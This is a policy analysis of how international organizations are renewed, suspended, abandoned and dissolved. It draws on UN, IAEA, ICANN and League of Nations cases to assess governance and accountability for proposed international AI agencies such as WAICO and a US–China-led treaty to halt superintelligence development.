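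### How a deadline ended a mission that most members wanted

On 30 October 2026 the Security Council failed to renew its peacekeeping mission in Western Sahara. Since 1991 the mission had monitored a ceasefire between Morocco, which controls most of the territory, and the Polisario Front, which seeks its independence. Council members disagreed about the terms on which the mission should continue, though it had made no finding against Russia.

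The United States proposed extending the UN mission for Western Sahara for another year under a different name, with Morocco's autonomy plan as the "only basis" for negotiations. Russia argued that this prejudged the outcome, as Gaston (2026) explains in *Beyond the Veto*. Russia vetoed the draft and then proposed renewing the existing mandate for a year. Xinhua's *Security Council fails to renew mandate of UN mission for Western Sahara* (2026) reports that the American draft received 11 votes. The Russian draft received three, with 11 abstentions. The United States voted against it, which would have counted as a veto if the draft had won the nine votes it needed.

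Both drafts would have kept peacekeepers in Western Sahara for another year. Without an end date, the mission would have stayed under its old terms while the argument went on. A deadline lets any veto-holder demand new terms in return for renewal. If two veto-holders demand incompatible terms, the body can end even though most members don't want it to. Gaston argues that the General Assembly could use its own powers to preserve some of the mission's functions.

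Majority voting reduces this danger but does not remove it. In October 2021 the UN Human Rights Council, where no country has a veto, voted 21 to 18 against renewing a group of experts who had documented abuses by all sides in Yemen's war. Saudi Arabia, which led one side in the war, had lobbied against the renewal, though it was not a Council member.

### Temporary arrangements that became permanent

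The Internet Governance Forum, an annual UN meeting where governments, companies and civil society discuss internet policy, began in 2006 with a five-year mandate. The General Assembly renewed the mandate for five more years in 2010 and for ten in 2015. It made the forum permanent on 17 December 2025, in its *Outcome document of the high-level meeting of the General Assembly*. The Internet Society's *WSIS+20 Reaffirms Multistakeholder Governance and a Lasting IGF* called the decision a significant victory.

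The Forum survived partly because its supporters needed only a majority in the Assembly, and partly because it cannot inspect or forbid anything, so no government would have gained much by closing it. Its survival is therefore weak evidence about how an AI inspectorate would fare under the same voting rule. The renewals may have improved the Forum, as members credited it in 2025 with better working methods and wider participation since the previous review. In 2035 they will next review the whole process that created the Forum, but its survival will no longer depend on the result. Governments can still restrain it through its budget. In 2025 they asked the Secretary-General to propose a sustainable way of funding it.

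The Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which most countries promise not to acquire nuclear weapons, came into force in 1970 and required its parties to hold a conference after 25 years. There they had to decide, by majority, whether to extend the treaty indefinitely or for one or more fixed periods. In May 1995 they extended it indefinitely without a vote.

Countries without nuclear weapons used the deadline to get the nuclear powers to accept a set of disarmament goals, including a treaty banning nuclear tests by 1996, and stronger reviews every five years. Negotiators finished the test ban on time, but it has never entered into force. The review conferences of 2005, 2015 and 2022 all ended without an agreed final document, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty continued regardless. By choosing permanence, the countries without nuclear weapons gave up their best opportunity to penalize the nuclear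 powers for slow disarmament. But extending the treaty for a series of fixed periods would have given any government considering a bomb a date to plan for, so they may still have made the right choice.

### The UN's attempt to clear out old mandates

Most UN mandates have no end date. A mandate is any instruction to the UN, from running an agency to writing a report. In his report *UN80 Initiative* (2025), UN Secretary-General Guterres counted more than 40,000 resolutions, decisions and presidential statements in which governments had issued mandates since 1946. UN bodies cited nearly 4,000 of these documents to justify their current budgets. More than 85 percent of the cited documents gave no instructions on review or termination.

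*Thoughts on the UN80 mandate review*, by the UN affairs blogger casquebleu, points out that open-ended mandates often lapse in practice when governments adopt a newer decision on the same subject or reorganize the office responsible, so thousands of pointless programs are not necessarily running. However, UN bodies were still using the nearly 4,000 documents to ask for money.

End dates may not help much, however. Guterres found that governments tend to renew mandates by default, even when the instructions for a review are clear. Since 2010, more than half of the General Assembly's resolutions on recurring subjects have closely resembled earlier versions. Members tried to streamline mandates as early as 1954 and again in 2006, when they examined mandates one by one in a process Guterres called "ultimately unmanageable".

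Guterres proposed expiry clauses for new resolutions. Human rights groups objected and, in a joint submission published by ISHR (2026), asked governments to protect human rights mandates from "arbitrary or standardised sunset provisions". The Yemen vote is an example of what might worry them.

In March 2026 the Assembly adopted a milder measure by 168 votes to 4, with Russia, Belarus, North Korea and Nicaragua against (United Nations, 2026). In *Mandate creation, implementation and review for an efficient and effective United Nations* (UN General Assembly, 2026), members agreed to put review clauses in all new and renewed mandates and encouraged reviews every three to five years, but they promised clauses for retiring mandates only "as appropriate". Mandates still continue by default, because members reaffirmed that each one stays valid until the UN has fully carried it out, it reaches its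 own end date, or governments decide to change or end it.

The Assembly also launched a review of its existing mandates but exempted those that create institutions, unless members agree otherwise. The exemption would probably cover the UN AI Panel, which has its own review clause. Guterres must list inactive, duplicative and completed mandates by the end of 2026, and a working group has until the end of March 2027 to consider his list. So far the effort has changed how governments are supposed to write mandates but does not appear to have ended any.

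### ICANN's overdue accountability review

A review clause may achieve little when missing the deadline has no consequences for anyone, as the example of ICANN shows. Its bylaws require a community team to review its accountability and transparency at least every five years. The third team began in December 2018, so the fourth should have begun by December 2023.

In May 2024 ICANN's board postponed the fourth accountability review and started a trial of a broader "holistic" review, which the third review team had recommended (ICANN, 2024). A year later the board ended the trial and postponed the accountability review again, this time without a new date. In ICANN's *Approved Resolutions* (2025), the board said that overlapping reviews were causing confusion and straining the community's resources. That is plausible, because volunteers do much of the work, but the board was also postponing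 a review that would have examined its own conduct.

Avri Doria, the former ICANN director, objected in a comment on Domain Incite's *ICANN to review reviews after review review request fails* that the fourth team could have repaired the review system itself. Doria thought the dispute was about power, because nobody outside a review team can control what it does. The evidence does not settle the board's motives, but it does show that missing the five-year deadline had no automatic consequences. Directors kept their seats, ICANN kept its budget, and ALAC's attempt to challenge the delay failed for lack of support from other groups.

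A community group is now consulting on a replacement. Domain Brief's *Eine ICANN-Arbeitsgruppe will die Überprüfungen auf zwei feste Formate reduzieren* describes the group's second draft, which proposes an accountability review every five years and a review of ICANN's whole structure every 15 years. A new committee could recommend postponing a review, but only with the agreement of the community's groups, so the board could not excuse itself from review. The proposed timetable starts in 2028, so the next accountability review may begin almost ten years after the last one did.

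### Choosing a default for an AI agency

The main argument for a sunset clause is that it makes a body's supporters justify keeping it. Without one, critics have to assemble a majority to abolish even a useless body, and most governments have more urgent things to do. The argument is strong for AI because the technology changes quickly. An agency designed to inspect large data centers might be of little use if developers learned to train dangerous models on scattered, smaller machines.

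But a government can use the same clause to threaten its inspectors. An agency that needs the consent of a country with a leading AI company every year has a reason to soften its findings about that company, and outsiders would never see what it left out. The lapsed monitors stand out because the Council renews most of its missions without much trouble, but the risk accumulates with each renewal. The chance of a veto would depend on what the agency had recently found, but if it were 5 percent each time, an agency that needed renewal every year would have about a 60 percent chance of getting through ten renewals. An agency that needed renewal every five years would have about a 90 percent chance of getting through the two it faced in the same decade.

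Staggered renewal is a compromise in which different powers expire in different years. Members might have to renew an agency's power to license models in 2030, its power to inspect data centers in 2032 and its research program in 2034. One refusal could not close the whole agency, and staff who lost one power could use the others to show what was going wrong. But staggered renewal also gives a hostile government more opportunities to bargain. Such a government could also end inspections and leave the licensing office to rely on whatever developers chose to report.

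Founders can also reverse the default, so that a measure takes effect unless members vote to stop it. The Security Council did this in 2015, when it endorsed the Iran nuclear deal and lifted its sanctions. The sanctions would return 30 days after a party to the deal complained of serious violations, unless the Council voted to keep them lifted. Britain, France and Germany complained in August 2025. A resolution to keep the sanctions lifted won only four votes, and the sanctions came back. Russia could have vetoed new sanctions but could not block the return of the old ones. Russia and China refuse to recognize the restored sanctions.

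The safest arrangement for an AI inspectorate is probably to let the agency and its inspectors continue unless a large majority of members votes to end them, with no veto for anyone. Sunset clauses would suit its technical rules better than the agency itself. A testing threshold could lapse after two years unless the agency's board renewed it, since a threshold set for this year's models will soon be out of date. An old threshold might still be better than none, so the board could extend it for a few months while it finished a replacement.

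The agency would still need outside reviews, and the penalty for skipping one would fall on its leaders, not its inspectors. If a review had not started by its deadline, national science academies could appoint the reviewers, and the executive head and board members could not seek another term until the reviewers had reported.

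## Withdrawal, suspension and dissolution

An international body with no end date lasts until its members act against it. A dissatisfied government can leave without persuading anyone else. Suspending or expelling another member, or closing the organization, requires the agreement of enough other governments.

### What treaty law allows

An organization's founding treaty normally sets the rules for who can leave or be forced out. Where it has no rule, lawyers turn to the 1969 *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties*. The table compares the Convention's rules with the clauses of the IAEA Statute.

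| Step | IAEA Statute | Vienna Convention |
|---|---|---|
| A member leaves | Written notice, at any time | As the treaty provides or all parties agree. If the treaty has no exit clause, only where the parties meant to allow exit or the treaty's nature implies it, on 12 months' notice |
| Members suspend another member | After persistent violations, if the Board recommends it and two-thirds of those voting in the General Conference agree | After a material breach, the other parties can unanimously suspend the treaty between themselves and the violator |
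| Members expel another member | No clause | After a material breach, the other parties can unanimously end the treaty between themselves and the violator |
| Members end the organization | No clause | As the treaty provides, or with the consent of every party |

A government can easily leave the IAEA by writing to the United States, which keeps the official records of the Agency's Statute. The Statute sets no notice period, but the departing member still owes its dues for that year and must honor its contracts for Agency projects. Closing the IAEA would be much harder, because the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties would require all of the roughly 180 members to consent. Two-thirds of them could perhaps close it by amending the Statute, but a government opposed to closure could object that abolishing the Agency is not an amendment.

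Under the Vienna Convention, a material breach means repudiating a treaty or violating a provision essential to its purpose. The other parties must normally act together to suspend or end the treaty in response. But if the breach "radically changes the position of every party", any of them can suspend its own obligations alone. The usual example is a disarmament treaty, and a treaty limiting AI might work the same way. Suppose ten countries promise not to train models above a certain size, and one secretly does so. Each of the other nine could then suspend its own promise. That would be fair to them, but if all nine did it, nobody would be bound by the limit. A treaty can also set its own rules on breach, so the founders could write in milder penalties.

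### How often governments leave

In *Why do Countries Walk Away from International Organizations?*, von Borzyskowski and Vabulas (2026) searched media reports and archives for exits from 534 formal organizations since 1914. They found 488, of which 387 were withdrawals and the rest suspensions. Withdrawals have averaged three or four a year and have not become more common. By some calculations, governments do not carry out about 90 percent of their threats to leave, and about half of those that do leave later return. The data probably miss some unreported departures from obscure bodies.

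Governments that leave an international organization usually want different policies from the other members and have failed to get them by other means. They also tend to be losing power relative to the other members, which gives them a reason to bargain before their position gets worse. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas found no consistent link between withdrawal and populism or nationalism.

They also found that governments are no more likely to leave organizations with tough enforcement. Daßler and Heinkelmann-Wild found more withdrawals from organizations with greater authority, but Dijkstra and Ghassim found no relationship between the two. An AI inspectorate would be unusual in any of these samples, because few international organizations have been able to forbid a technology that their most powerful members were racing to develop.

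### The American withdrawals of 2025 and 2026

President Trump ordered the United States out of the World Health Organization (WHO) in January 2025, and the withdrawal took effect a year later. WHO's constitution has no exit clause, but when the United States joined in 1948, it reserved the right to leave on a year's notice if it paid its dues for the current year in full. The United States left owing about $260 million, and WHO could not collect the money or stop the withdrawal.

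The United States had been WHO's largest government funder. WHO's remaining members cut the planned budget for 2026 and 2027 by about a fifth, to $4.2 billion, and WHO set out to cut almost a quarter of its staff. Argentina announced its own withdrawal within weeks of the American order. However, WHO's members adopted a pandemic agreement in May 2025, and von Borzyskowski and Vabulas suggest that this might have been impossible if the United States had taken part. That would be hard to prove, because the negotiations had begun more than three years before the Americans left.

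The United States announced in July 2025 that it would also leave UNESCO, the UN's education and culture agency, on 31 December 2026. It has left and rejoined UNESCO twice before. UNESCO said American money made up about 8 percent of its total budget and that it was not planning layoffs. It had already lost American dues in 2011, when the United States stopped paying because members had admitted Palestine. That loss probably helped UNESCO prepare, and it also reduced what the United States could gain by leaving again.

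A much longer list followed on 7 January 2026. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Withdraws the United States from International Organizations* (2026) lists 66 bodies, 31 of which belong to the UN. The Federal Register's *Withdrawing the United States From International Organizations, Conventions, and Treaties* (2026) gives the full list, which includes the IPCC, the UN climate convention and the International Law Commission. The US government no longer contributes to the IPCC's budget, which was already in dispute, and no longer has a say over the wording of the IPCC's summaries. American scientists can still work as IPCC authors, because observer organizations may nominate them.

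The list is less drastic than its length suggests. The United States belongs to about 90 formal intergovernmental organizations, and von Borzyskowski and Vabulas found only a handful of these on the list. Most of the other non-UN bodies listed are forums, coalitions, funds or programs. The UN University, which published their analysis, is on the list but has no member states, so the United States cannot leave it. The administration kept the United States in the UN, where it has a veto, and in the World Bank, where it has the most votes.

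For UN bodies, the Federal Register text defines withdrawal as ceasing to participate or pay "to the extent permitted by law". Some of these bodies are departments of the UN Secretariat, which members fund through their general UN dues. A government that refuses to pay for one of them is withholding part of those dues.

### Withholding dues without leaving

Withholding dues is milder than leaving because the government keeps its seat and, for a while, its vote. An IAEA member loses its vote when its arrears reach two years' dues, so a member whose dues are $100 million a year can fall $199 million behind and still vote. It can then leave that debt unpaid indefinitely and keep its vote by paying each new bill in full. The UN has a similar rule.

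Large contributors can get concessions by withholding payment. By the late 1990s the United States owed the UN more than $1 billion and was close to losing its vote in the General Assembly. In 1999 Congress agreed to pay $926 million in stages if the UN met certain conditions, including a smaller American share of the budget. The Assembly cut that share from 25 to 22 percent in December 2000, so other governments had to pay more even though they had not fallen behind.

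Budget pressure can do good, as when it helped create the World Bank's Inspection Panel. But the government that withholds money sets both the standard and the penalty, and nobody checks whether its demand is reasonable.

### Suspending and expelling Russia

On 7 April 2022, six weeks after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, the UN General Assembly suspended Russia from the Human Rights Council by 93 votes to 24, with 58 abstentions. Suspension requires two-thirds of those voting, and abstentions don't count as votes, so 78 votes would have been enough. If abstentions had counted, the 93 votes would have been 53 percent of the total, and Russia would have kept its seat.

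Russia announced the same day that it was leaving the Council. The Council could still examine Russia, as it can any country, and in October 2022 it created a post for an independent expert to monitor human rights there. Russia ran for a seat again a year later and lost.

The Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe, an organization of European states that promotes human rights, took away the Russian delegation's voting rights in 2014 over the annexation of Crimea. Russia stopped paying its dues in 2017, which cost the organization about €33 million a year. In June 2019 the Assembly restored the delegation's rights, although Russia had not given up Crimea, and Russia resumed payment. Money was not the only reason for the decision, since its supporters also wanted to keep Russians' access to the European Court of Human Rights.

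The Council of Europe suspended Russia the day after it invaded Ukraine in 2022. On 15 March the Parliamentary Assembly voted 216 to 0, with three abstentions, that Russia could no longer be a member. Russia gave notice of withdrawal that day, which would have let it remain until the end of the year, but ministers from the other member states ended its membership the next day.

Russia's expulsion from the Council of Europe hurt people in Russia as well as their government. The European Court of Human Rights cannot hear complaints about anything Russia did after 16 September 2022, although more of the Court's pending cases had concerned Russia than any other country. For an inspectorate, suspending a member's vote while continuing to inspect it makes more sense than expelling it. The IAEA Statute comes close to this by allowing members to suspend a violator's rights and privileges but not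 its obligations.

A suspended government may leave in protest. Mali, Burkina Faso and Niger withdrew from the West African bloc ECOWAS after it suspended them over military coups. The most powerful countries may be impossible to suspend. Suspension or expulsion from the UN as a whole requires a recommendation from the Security Council, where permanent members can use their veto to protect themselves and friendly governments. In 1974 the United States, Britain and France vetoed the expulsion of South Africa.

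### How the League of Nations ended

The League of Nations, founded after the First World War to prevent another, had 58 members at its peak. Japan and Germany gave notice of withdrawal in 1933, and Italy in 1937. The League expelled the Soviet Union in 1939 for attacking Finland. By 1945 the victorious powers had created the UN to replace the League. The League's Covenant had no clause on dissolution.

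The UN General Assembly agreed in February 1946 to take over the League of Nations' property and some of its functions. The League's Assembly then met in Geneva and resolved on 18 April to dissolve the organization. From the next day, the League existed only to wind up its affairs. A Board of Liquidation paid its debts, divided the remaining money and finished work in July 1947. The UN received the League's headquarters, library and archives, and credited League members with their shares of the value.

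The League's staff did less well. The UN hired some of them, but they had no automatic right to a new post. In February 1946 the League's Administrative Tribunal ruled that the League owed a group of dismissed officials more compensation. The Assembly refused to pay, and once the League was dissolved, the officials had no employer to claim against. The tribunal passed to the International Labour Organization, and in 2003 it ruled for José Bustani.

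The League of Nations' dissolution also left a dispute about supervision. South Africa had governed South West Africa, now Namibia, under a League mandate that required it to report on its administration. It argued that this duty had ended with the League. The International Court of Justice advised in 1950 that the duty continued and that the UN should take over supervision, but South Africa did not accept this. The founders of an AI agency could avoid such a dispute by naming a successor for each inspection duty. They would also need to decide who receives the agency's confidential files, which might include a developer's trade secrets or tests that show how to misuse a model.

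### Who can close each kind of body

| Legal form | Who can end it |
|---|---|
| Treaty organization | The majority its treaty specifies; otherwise all its members |
| UN subsidiary organ | The UN body that created it, by resolution |
| California nonprofit, such as ICANN | Its directors, with the approval of its legal members if it has any; a court, if the attorney general proves serious abuses |
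| Swiss foundation, such as the Global Fund | The supervisory authority, if its purpose has become unattainable, unlawful or immoral |
| Informal network | Its members, by ceasing to take part |

Foreign governments have no direct power to close a nonprofit, even if its decisions affect their citizens. Its directors cannot simply share out the money either. In California, when a charity dissolves, its remaining assets must go to charitable purposes under the attorney general's supervision. A Swiss foundation is even more independent of its founders, who normally cannot dissolve it just because they have changed their minds.

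An informal network is easy to close, but closing it is a weak way to hold it to account. If central banks stopped attending the Basel Committee, its standards would remain in national law until each country repealed them.

### How organizations die

Of 561 intergovernmental organizations founded between 1815 and 2005, 218 (39 percent) had ceased to exist by 2015, after an average of 23 years. These include 61 that were replaced by a successor and 40 that merged with another body. Members dissolved 58 outright and let 48 become inactive. Global organizations and those with many members tended to last longer. Technical and scientific bodies also tended to survive, while security organizations were more likely to disappear without a replacement. An AI inspectorate would have features of both technical and security organizations.

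Large organizations are less likely to dissolve. *The Death of Major International Organizations* identifies only 21 major ones that have ceased to exist since 1815. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni's *What Kills International Organizations?*, which covers 1815 to 2016, finds that external shocks are a leading cause of dissolution. Many organizations ended around the two world wars, for example, which suggests that members often close a body because the world has changed rather than because it has performed badly.

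International organizations usually survive when members withdraw. *When do member state withdrawals lead to the death of international organizations?* (von Borzyskowski and Vabulas, 2024) followed 532 organizations from 1909 to 2014. It counted an organization as dead if it had fewer than three members, held no full meeting for ten years or closed its secretariat. It did not count organizations that merged or had successors as dead, which helps explain why it found only 136 deaths. On average, a member's departure did not significantly raise the risk of death in the following year, and neither did the departure of several members at once.

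When founding members left an international organization, its risk of ceasing to exist rose to about five times the usual level. This estimate rests on few cases, because only 7 percent of the organizations that ceased to exist did so after a withdrawal. The founders may have left because the organization was already failing, as happened with the Warsaw Pact at the end of the Cold War.

The study's most surprising result is that organizations were more likely to survive after an economically powerful state left. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas suggest that the remaining members reform the organization or unite behind it. That may be true in some cases, but the statistical result is weaker than it looks. The estimate is extreme, probably because no organization in the sample died in the year after such a departure. Of the 51 organizations that powerful states left, five did eventually die.

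An organization can also survive without doing much. *Life, Death, or Zombie?* (Gray, 2018) examined international economic organizations since 1950. Gray classed them as alive if they met at least once a year and made some progress toward their goals, and as dead if they never met and showed no visible activity. "Zombies" kept operating but achieved much less than their mandates called for. About 52 percent were alive, 38 percent were zombies and 10 percent were dead. Gray argues that organizations stay alive when they can attract talented staff and give them freedom to make policy.

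The Arab Maghreb Union, an economic bloc in North Africa, held no full meetings for 18 years after 1994, but it never formally closed. A single member can also disable part of a healthy organization. The United States has blocked the appointment of judges to the World Trade Organization's appeals body, which has been unable to hear cases since 2019. A count of withdrawals or dissolutions would include neither problem. In a later policy brief, Gray proposes comparing an organization's meetings and activities with its past record, which would detect such a decline earlier.

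### Whether the threat of exit keeps a body accountable

Governments can use the threat of leaving to demand better performance. In 2018 the United States threatened to leave the Universal Postal Union, which sets the rules for international mail, because it thought the charges favored China. It won lower costs and stayed. In 1995 the United States announced it would leave the UN Industrial Development Organization, calling it ineffective. The organization lost a quarter of its budget, cut its staff and restructured. Britain and Germany decided to stay because of the reforms, but the United States never returned.

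Small states cannot expect the same response. The Seychelles left the Southern African Development Community in 2003 because it saw little justification for its annual dues of $550,000. The organization carried on and admitted new members, and the Seychelles rejoined once its finances had improved. Its withdrawal saved it some money, but there is no sign that it changed the organization.

A right to leave can matter to small states before they join. Organizations created between 1945 and 2014 were more likely to have exit clauses if they decided by majority vote than if they required unanimity. Governments seem to want a way out in case the majority later imposes policies they dislike. An AI agency without an exit clause might therefore attract fewer members.

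Exit can also free a government from rules that other countries need it to follow. Japan spent years trying to persuade the International Whaling Commission to lift its ban on commercial whaling, then left and was no longer bound by it. North Korea left the IAEA in 1994, but it was still obliged to accept inspections under a separate safeguards agreement tied to the Non-Proliferation Treaty. It had to leave the treaty as well to escape that agreement.

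North Korea gave the required three months' notice of withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty in March 1993, then "suspended" it one day before it took effect. In January 2003 it said only the last day of the notice period remained, and in 2006 it tested a nuclear weapon. The Vienna Convention lets a government revoke a notice before it takes effect, but has no provision for pausing one. The treaty's members have never agreed on whether the withdrawal was valid.

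Fear of the consequences may keep some governments from leaving an international organization. *The Consequences of IO Withdrawal for Exiting States* (von Borzyskowski and Vabulas, 2025) argues that withdrawal damages a country's reputation for keeping commitments and makes others less willing to cooperate with it. Bakaki and Böhmelt found that countries that left economic organizations were less likely to sign a bilateral trade agreement the following year. But a country with a large lead in AI might leave anyway, especially if others still wanted to buy its models.

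The founders of an AI inspectorate could make its governing bodies easy for governments to leave but its inspections harder to escape. They could put the duty to accept inspectors in a separate treaty, as with nuclear safeguards, and require a year's notice to leave it, with inspections continuing during that year. They could also make access to advanced chips depend on inspection. The IAEA's Board can ask a country that fails to correct a violation to return nuclear material and equipment supplied through the Agency. A similar rule for chips would give the remaining members leverage over a country that left, but only if they made the chips and that country could not make its own.

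## Who could discipline or dissolve the AI bodies now proposed

The AI bodies now proposed range from a cooperation organization in Shanghai, which would train people and arrange partnerships, to a treaty organization that could stop any large training run in the world. A government unhappy with the Shanghai organization could probably ignore it with few consequences. A country that defied the treaty organization might face sanctions, so the rules for overruling and removing the organization's leaders would matter far more.

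### The new organization in Shanghai

Twenty-nine countries signed the agreement creating the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) on 16 July 2026. *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2026) describes it as an independent intergovernmental organization that will promote cooperation and global governance on AI. The first signatories came from Asia, Africa, Latin America and Europe, and included Russia, Indonesia, Pakistan and Kazakhstan but not the United States. Eight more countries, including Iran, Vietnam and Tanzania, signed at the end of July (CCTV News, *又有多国签署《关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定》*, 2026). By November the Chinese government counted 38 founding members (曹 and 孙, *外交部：欢迎并期待更多国家加入世界人工智能合作组织*, 2026).

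At least two of the 38 signatories have formally approved the agreement. China's legislature ratified it on 6 November, according to Beijing Daily's *全国人民代表大会常务委员会关于批准《关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定》的决定* (2026). Russia's government accepted it later that month and told its foreign ministry to notify China, according to Казаков's *Принято соглашение о создании Всемирной организации сотрудничества по ИИ* (2026). Other governments may have approved it with less publicity. A signature alone does not bind a country to a treaty that requires ratification, so some signatories may not have any duties yet. It is also unclear how many approvals the agreement needs before it takes effect.

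The agreement includes rules on WAICO's organs, decision-making and membership, according to *世界人工智能合作组织未来将重点开展三方面工作* (孙 and 周, 2026). Searches in English, Chinese and Russian found only summaries of the agreement, though an official gazette may carry the full text. The summaries do not specify who appoints the organization's head or by what majority, who can dismiss that person, who audits the accounts, or how members can leave or close the organization. They mention sovereign equality and consultation among members. Those principles are equally consistent with one vote per country, which would let 20 of the 38 countries outvote China, and with a consensus rule, which would let China block any decision.

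China would have a lot of influence under either rule because it proposed the organization, hosts it and will probably be its largest funder. A host also decides who may enter the country. In 1988 the United States refused Yasser Arafat a visa to address the UN in New York, so the General Assembly moved its debate to Geneva. WAICO's members could protect themselves by requiring China to admit every delegate and by reserving the right to meet elsewhere.

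WAICO could do only limited harm, because Chinese officials describe it as a platform for exchange that will not put "unnecessary" restrictions on any country's AI development. Its priority is to give developing countries better access to AI through training, joint research and technical help. It also plans to match countries that need technology with those that can supply it, which could lead to favoritism. Suppose Tanzania's health ministry wants a system that reads X-rays, and WAICO's staff recommend a Chinese supplier over an Indian one. The recommendation might be sound, but the Indian company would reasonably want to know the reasons. An outside auditor and published criteria for recommending suppliers would probably help more than elaborate rules for dissolving the organization.

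At the founding conference, Secretary-General Guterres said that AI "cannot be governed by a handful of countries or a handful of companies", according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). However, one of the most detailed proposals for a strong agency would initially put two countries in charge.

### A treaty run by the United States and China

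The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American nonprofit, believes that superintelligent AI built with anything like current methods would probably wipe out humanity. In November 2025 it published a full draft treaty to prevent this. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes that the United States and China lead a coalition that halts the development of more capable AI, possibly for decades.

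The draft bans training runs that use more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, about a third of what the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 required. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ need approval, and smaller ones face no oversight. Anyone with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep their chips in a facility open to monitoring. Sixteen H100s running at full speed would need about two years to reach the banned level, so a developer would struggle to reach it secretly with an unmonitored cluster.

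A Coalition Technical Body would run this system under a Director-General. An Executive Council, at first only the United States and China, would set policy, adopt the budget and supervise the technical staff. Scher and colleagues compare the council to the IAEA's Board of Governors, but its rules are very different.

| Question | Draft treaty | IAEA |
|---|---|---|
| Who governs | The United States and China at first | A board of 35 states |
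| Who appoints the head | Both Council members together, for four years, renewable once | Two-thirds of Board votes cast, with the General Conference's approval, for four years |
| Who can remove the head | The Council, apparently only if both members agree | No clause |
| Who can overrule the technical staff | Either Council member alone | Normally a majority of Board votes cast |
| Where outsiders can complain | No procedure in the articles on governance and training | No complaints office for individuals |
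| Who audits the accounts | The article on governance names no outside auditor | The head of a member state's national audit office |
| How it could end | In practice, if either Council member stopped taking part | No clause; probably needs the consent of all members |

The two bodies differ most when a powerful member breaks the rules. A government under suspicion has at most one of the 35 votes on the IAEA's Board, but on the draft treaty's Council it could be one of two members, each with a veto.

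Scher and colleagues defend this structure as realistic. The two countries lead in AI, so no agreement would work without them, and neither would let a majority of other governments decide what its companies may build. A small Council can also change the rules faster than a large one. These are good reasons to give both countries a strong position, but they don't require giving each one a veto over every kind of decision.

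### What two vetoes prevent

Under the draft, a developer that wants to train a model in the monitored range needs written approval from an American inspector and a Chinese one, both on site. If the United States gained control of the technical staff and persuaded them to overlook a dangerous American project, the Chinese inspector could still refuse to approve it. China would have a strong motive to check carefully, because it would not want an American company to get ahead. This veto is a better safeguard than the good intentions of international officials, and it works without anyone having to prove misconduct first.

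The same rule would allow either government to hold back a harmless project. If a French company wanted to train a model to design antibiotics, an American inspector could refuse because an American company was working on the same thing. The article on training does not require the inspector to give reasons and provides no appeal. The technical body can exempt medical technology and other activities that its head considers safe, but the United States could veto an exemption too.

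The French company would also have to report its training code and data before starting, and the technical body would share information about the project with the American and Chinese governments. To limit the risk of theft, the draft would require staff access to the data to be supervised and logged, and would bar inspectors from taking storage devices away. But these rules would not stop an inspector from remembering a clever method. Scher and colleagues accept that verification could leak sensitive information.

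The vetoes are much less effective once a training run is under way. If monitoring turns up worrying behavior, the technical body can order the developer to pause. But each Council member can veto the technical body's decisions, and the draft makes no exception for pauses. China could therefore refuse permission for an American run before it started but might be unable to stop it a week later, because the United States could veto the pause. The danger may only become visible during training, since Scher and colleagues point out that nobody can confidently predict before training what a model will be able to do.

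Inspections could run into the same problem. Under the draft, the Council approves "challenge inspections", which are visits to sites where someone suspects cheating. If approval requires consensus, either government could block an inspection of its own territory. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, which Scher and colleagues cite as their model for these inspections, an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the Executive Council votes within 12 hours to stop it. Neither the accuser nor the accused can vote.

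Each power could also monitor the other independently. The draft explicitly protects satellites, intercepted communications and other national intelligence methods, and Scher and colleagues expect the two countries to run their own verification in parallel with the technical body. If China blocked an inspection, the United States could still look for a hidden data center by its power use. It could also retaliate by refusing approval for every Chinese training run. The strongest members could therefore punish each other, but not through an impartial process, and a false accusation could end the agreement.

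Smaller countries would have few such options. They would have no vote on the Council, though it could invite some of them to join its discussions. If India suspected the United States and China of secretly exceeding the limit, it could leave or refuse to cooperate, but Scher and colleagues expect the two powers to bring reluctant countries in through influence, backed by sanctions if necessary. India also could not withhold money, because only Council members would pay for the regular budget. This would spare poor countries the cost but remove one of the few means of pressure that members of other international organizations have.

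Scher and colleagues expect that the Council might admit more countries that have significant power or a hold over part of the AI supply chain. Under a consensus rule, though, each new member would add another veto. If each member independently had a 90 percent chance of supporting a necessary change, two members would agree 81 percent of the time and five members only 59 percent. Governments don't decide independently, and allies might vote together, but the Council would still find it harder to act as it became more representative.

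### Emergencies and the Director-General

The draft contains one partial remedy for deadlock. If delay would pose a security risk, the Director-General can immediately change the training limits, the permitted size of unmonitored clusters or the boundaries of restricted research. The change lapses after thirty days unless the Council approves it.

Suppose researchers find a method that makes models ten times more capable for the same amount of computing, and the Director-General lowers the limit from 10²⁴ to 10²³ operations. China agrees, but the United States has a company that is about to exceed the new limit, so it lets the change lapse on the thirty-first day. The old limit would return even though the method still existed. If the Director-General had lowered the limit by mistake, however, the automatic expiry would protect developers from an order that nobody had reviewed.

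The wording does not make clear whether a Council member can use its general veto during the thirty days, which would make the emergency power almost useless. It also does not forbid the Director-General from issuing the same order again when it expires. The Director-General could perhaps keep an emergency limit in force for years by renewing it every month, even if one or both governments opposed it. Allowing only one renewal, while independent experts review the evidence, could fix this.

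Appointing and recalling the Director-General involves the same trade-off as the other decisions. Recall appears to need the agreement of both Washington and Beijing, so neither could remove a Director-General by winning a vote among other members, as the United States did with José Bustani. A Director-General who annoyed Washington could keep the job as long as Beijing opposed the dismissal. But if China had bribed the Director-General, it could also block the removal, however strong the evidence.

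This protection would weaken toward the end of the first term, because either government could block a second one. A head who hoped to stay would need to please both, and in the fourth year might avoid any finding that seriously embarrassed either. A single longer term would remove this incentive, as it does for the head of the UN's oversight office. The draft's article on governance also does not name an acting head, so if the two governments could not agree on a successor, it would be unclear who could issue emergency orders.

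A better division would require both the United States and China to agree before anyone could exceed the limits, but would not let either country block an inspection or a short pause. An independent panel, with reviewers from the two countries in a minority, could then examine the evidence within a few weeks. The two countries might reject this as a loss of sovereignty. They would lose the power to delay an inspection or overturn a temporary order, but would keep their veto over any permanent change in what they may build.

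### Proposals that rely on national enforcement

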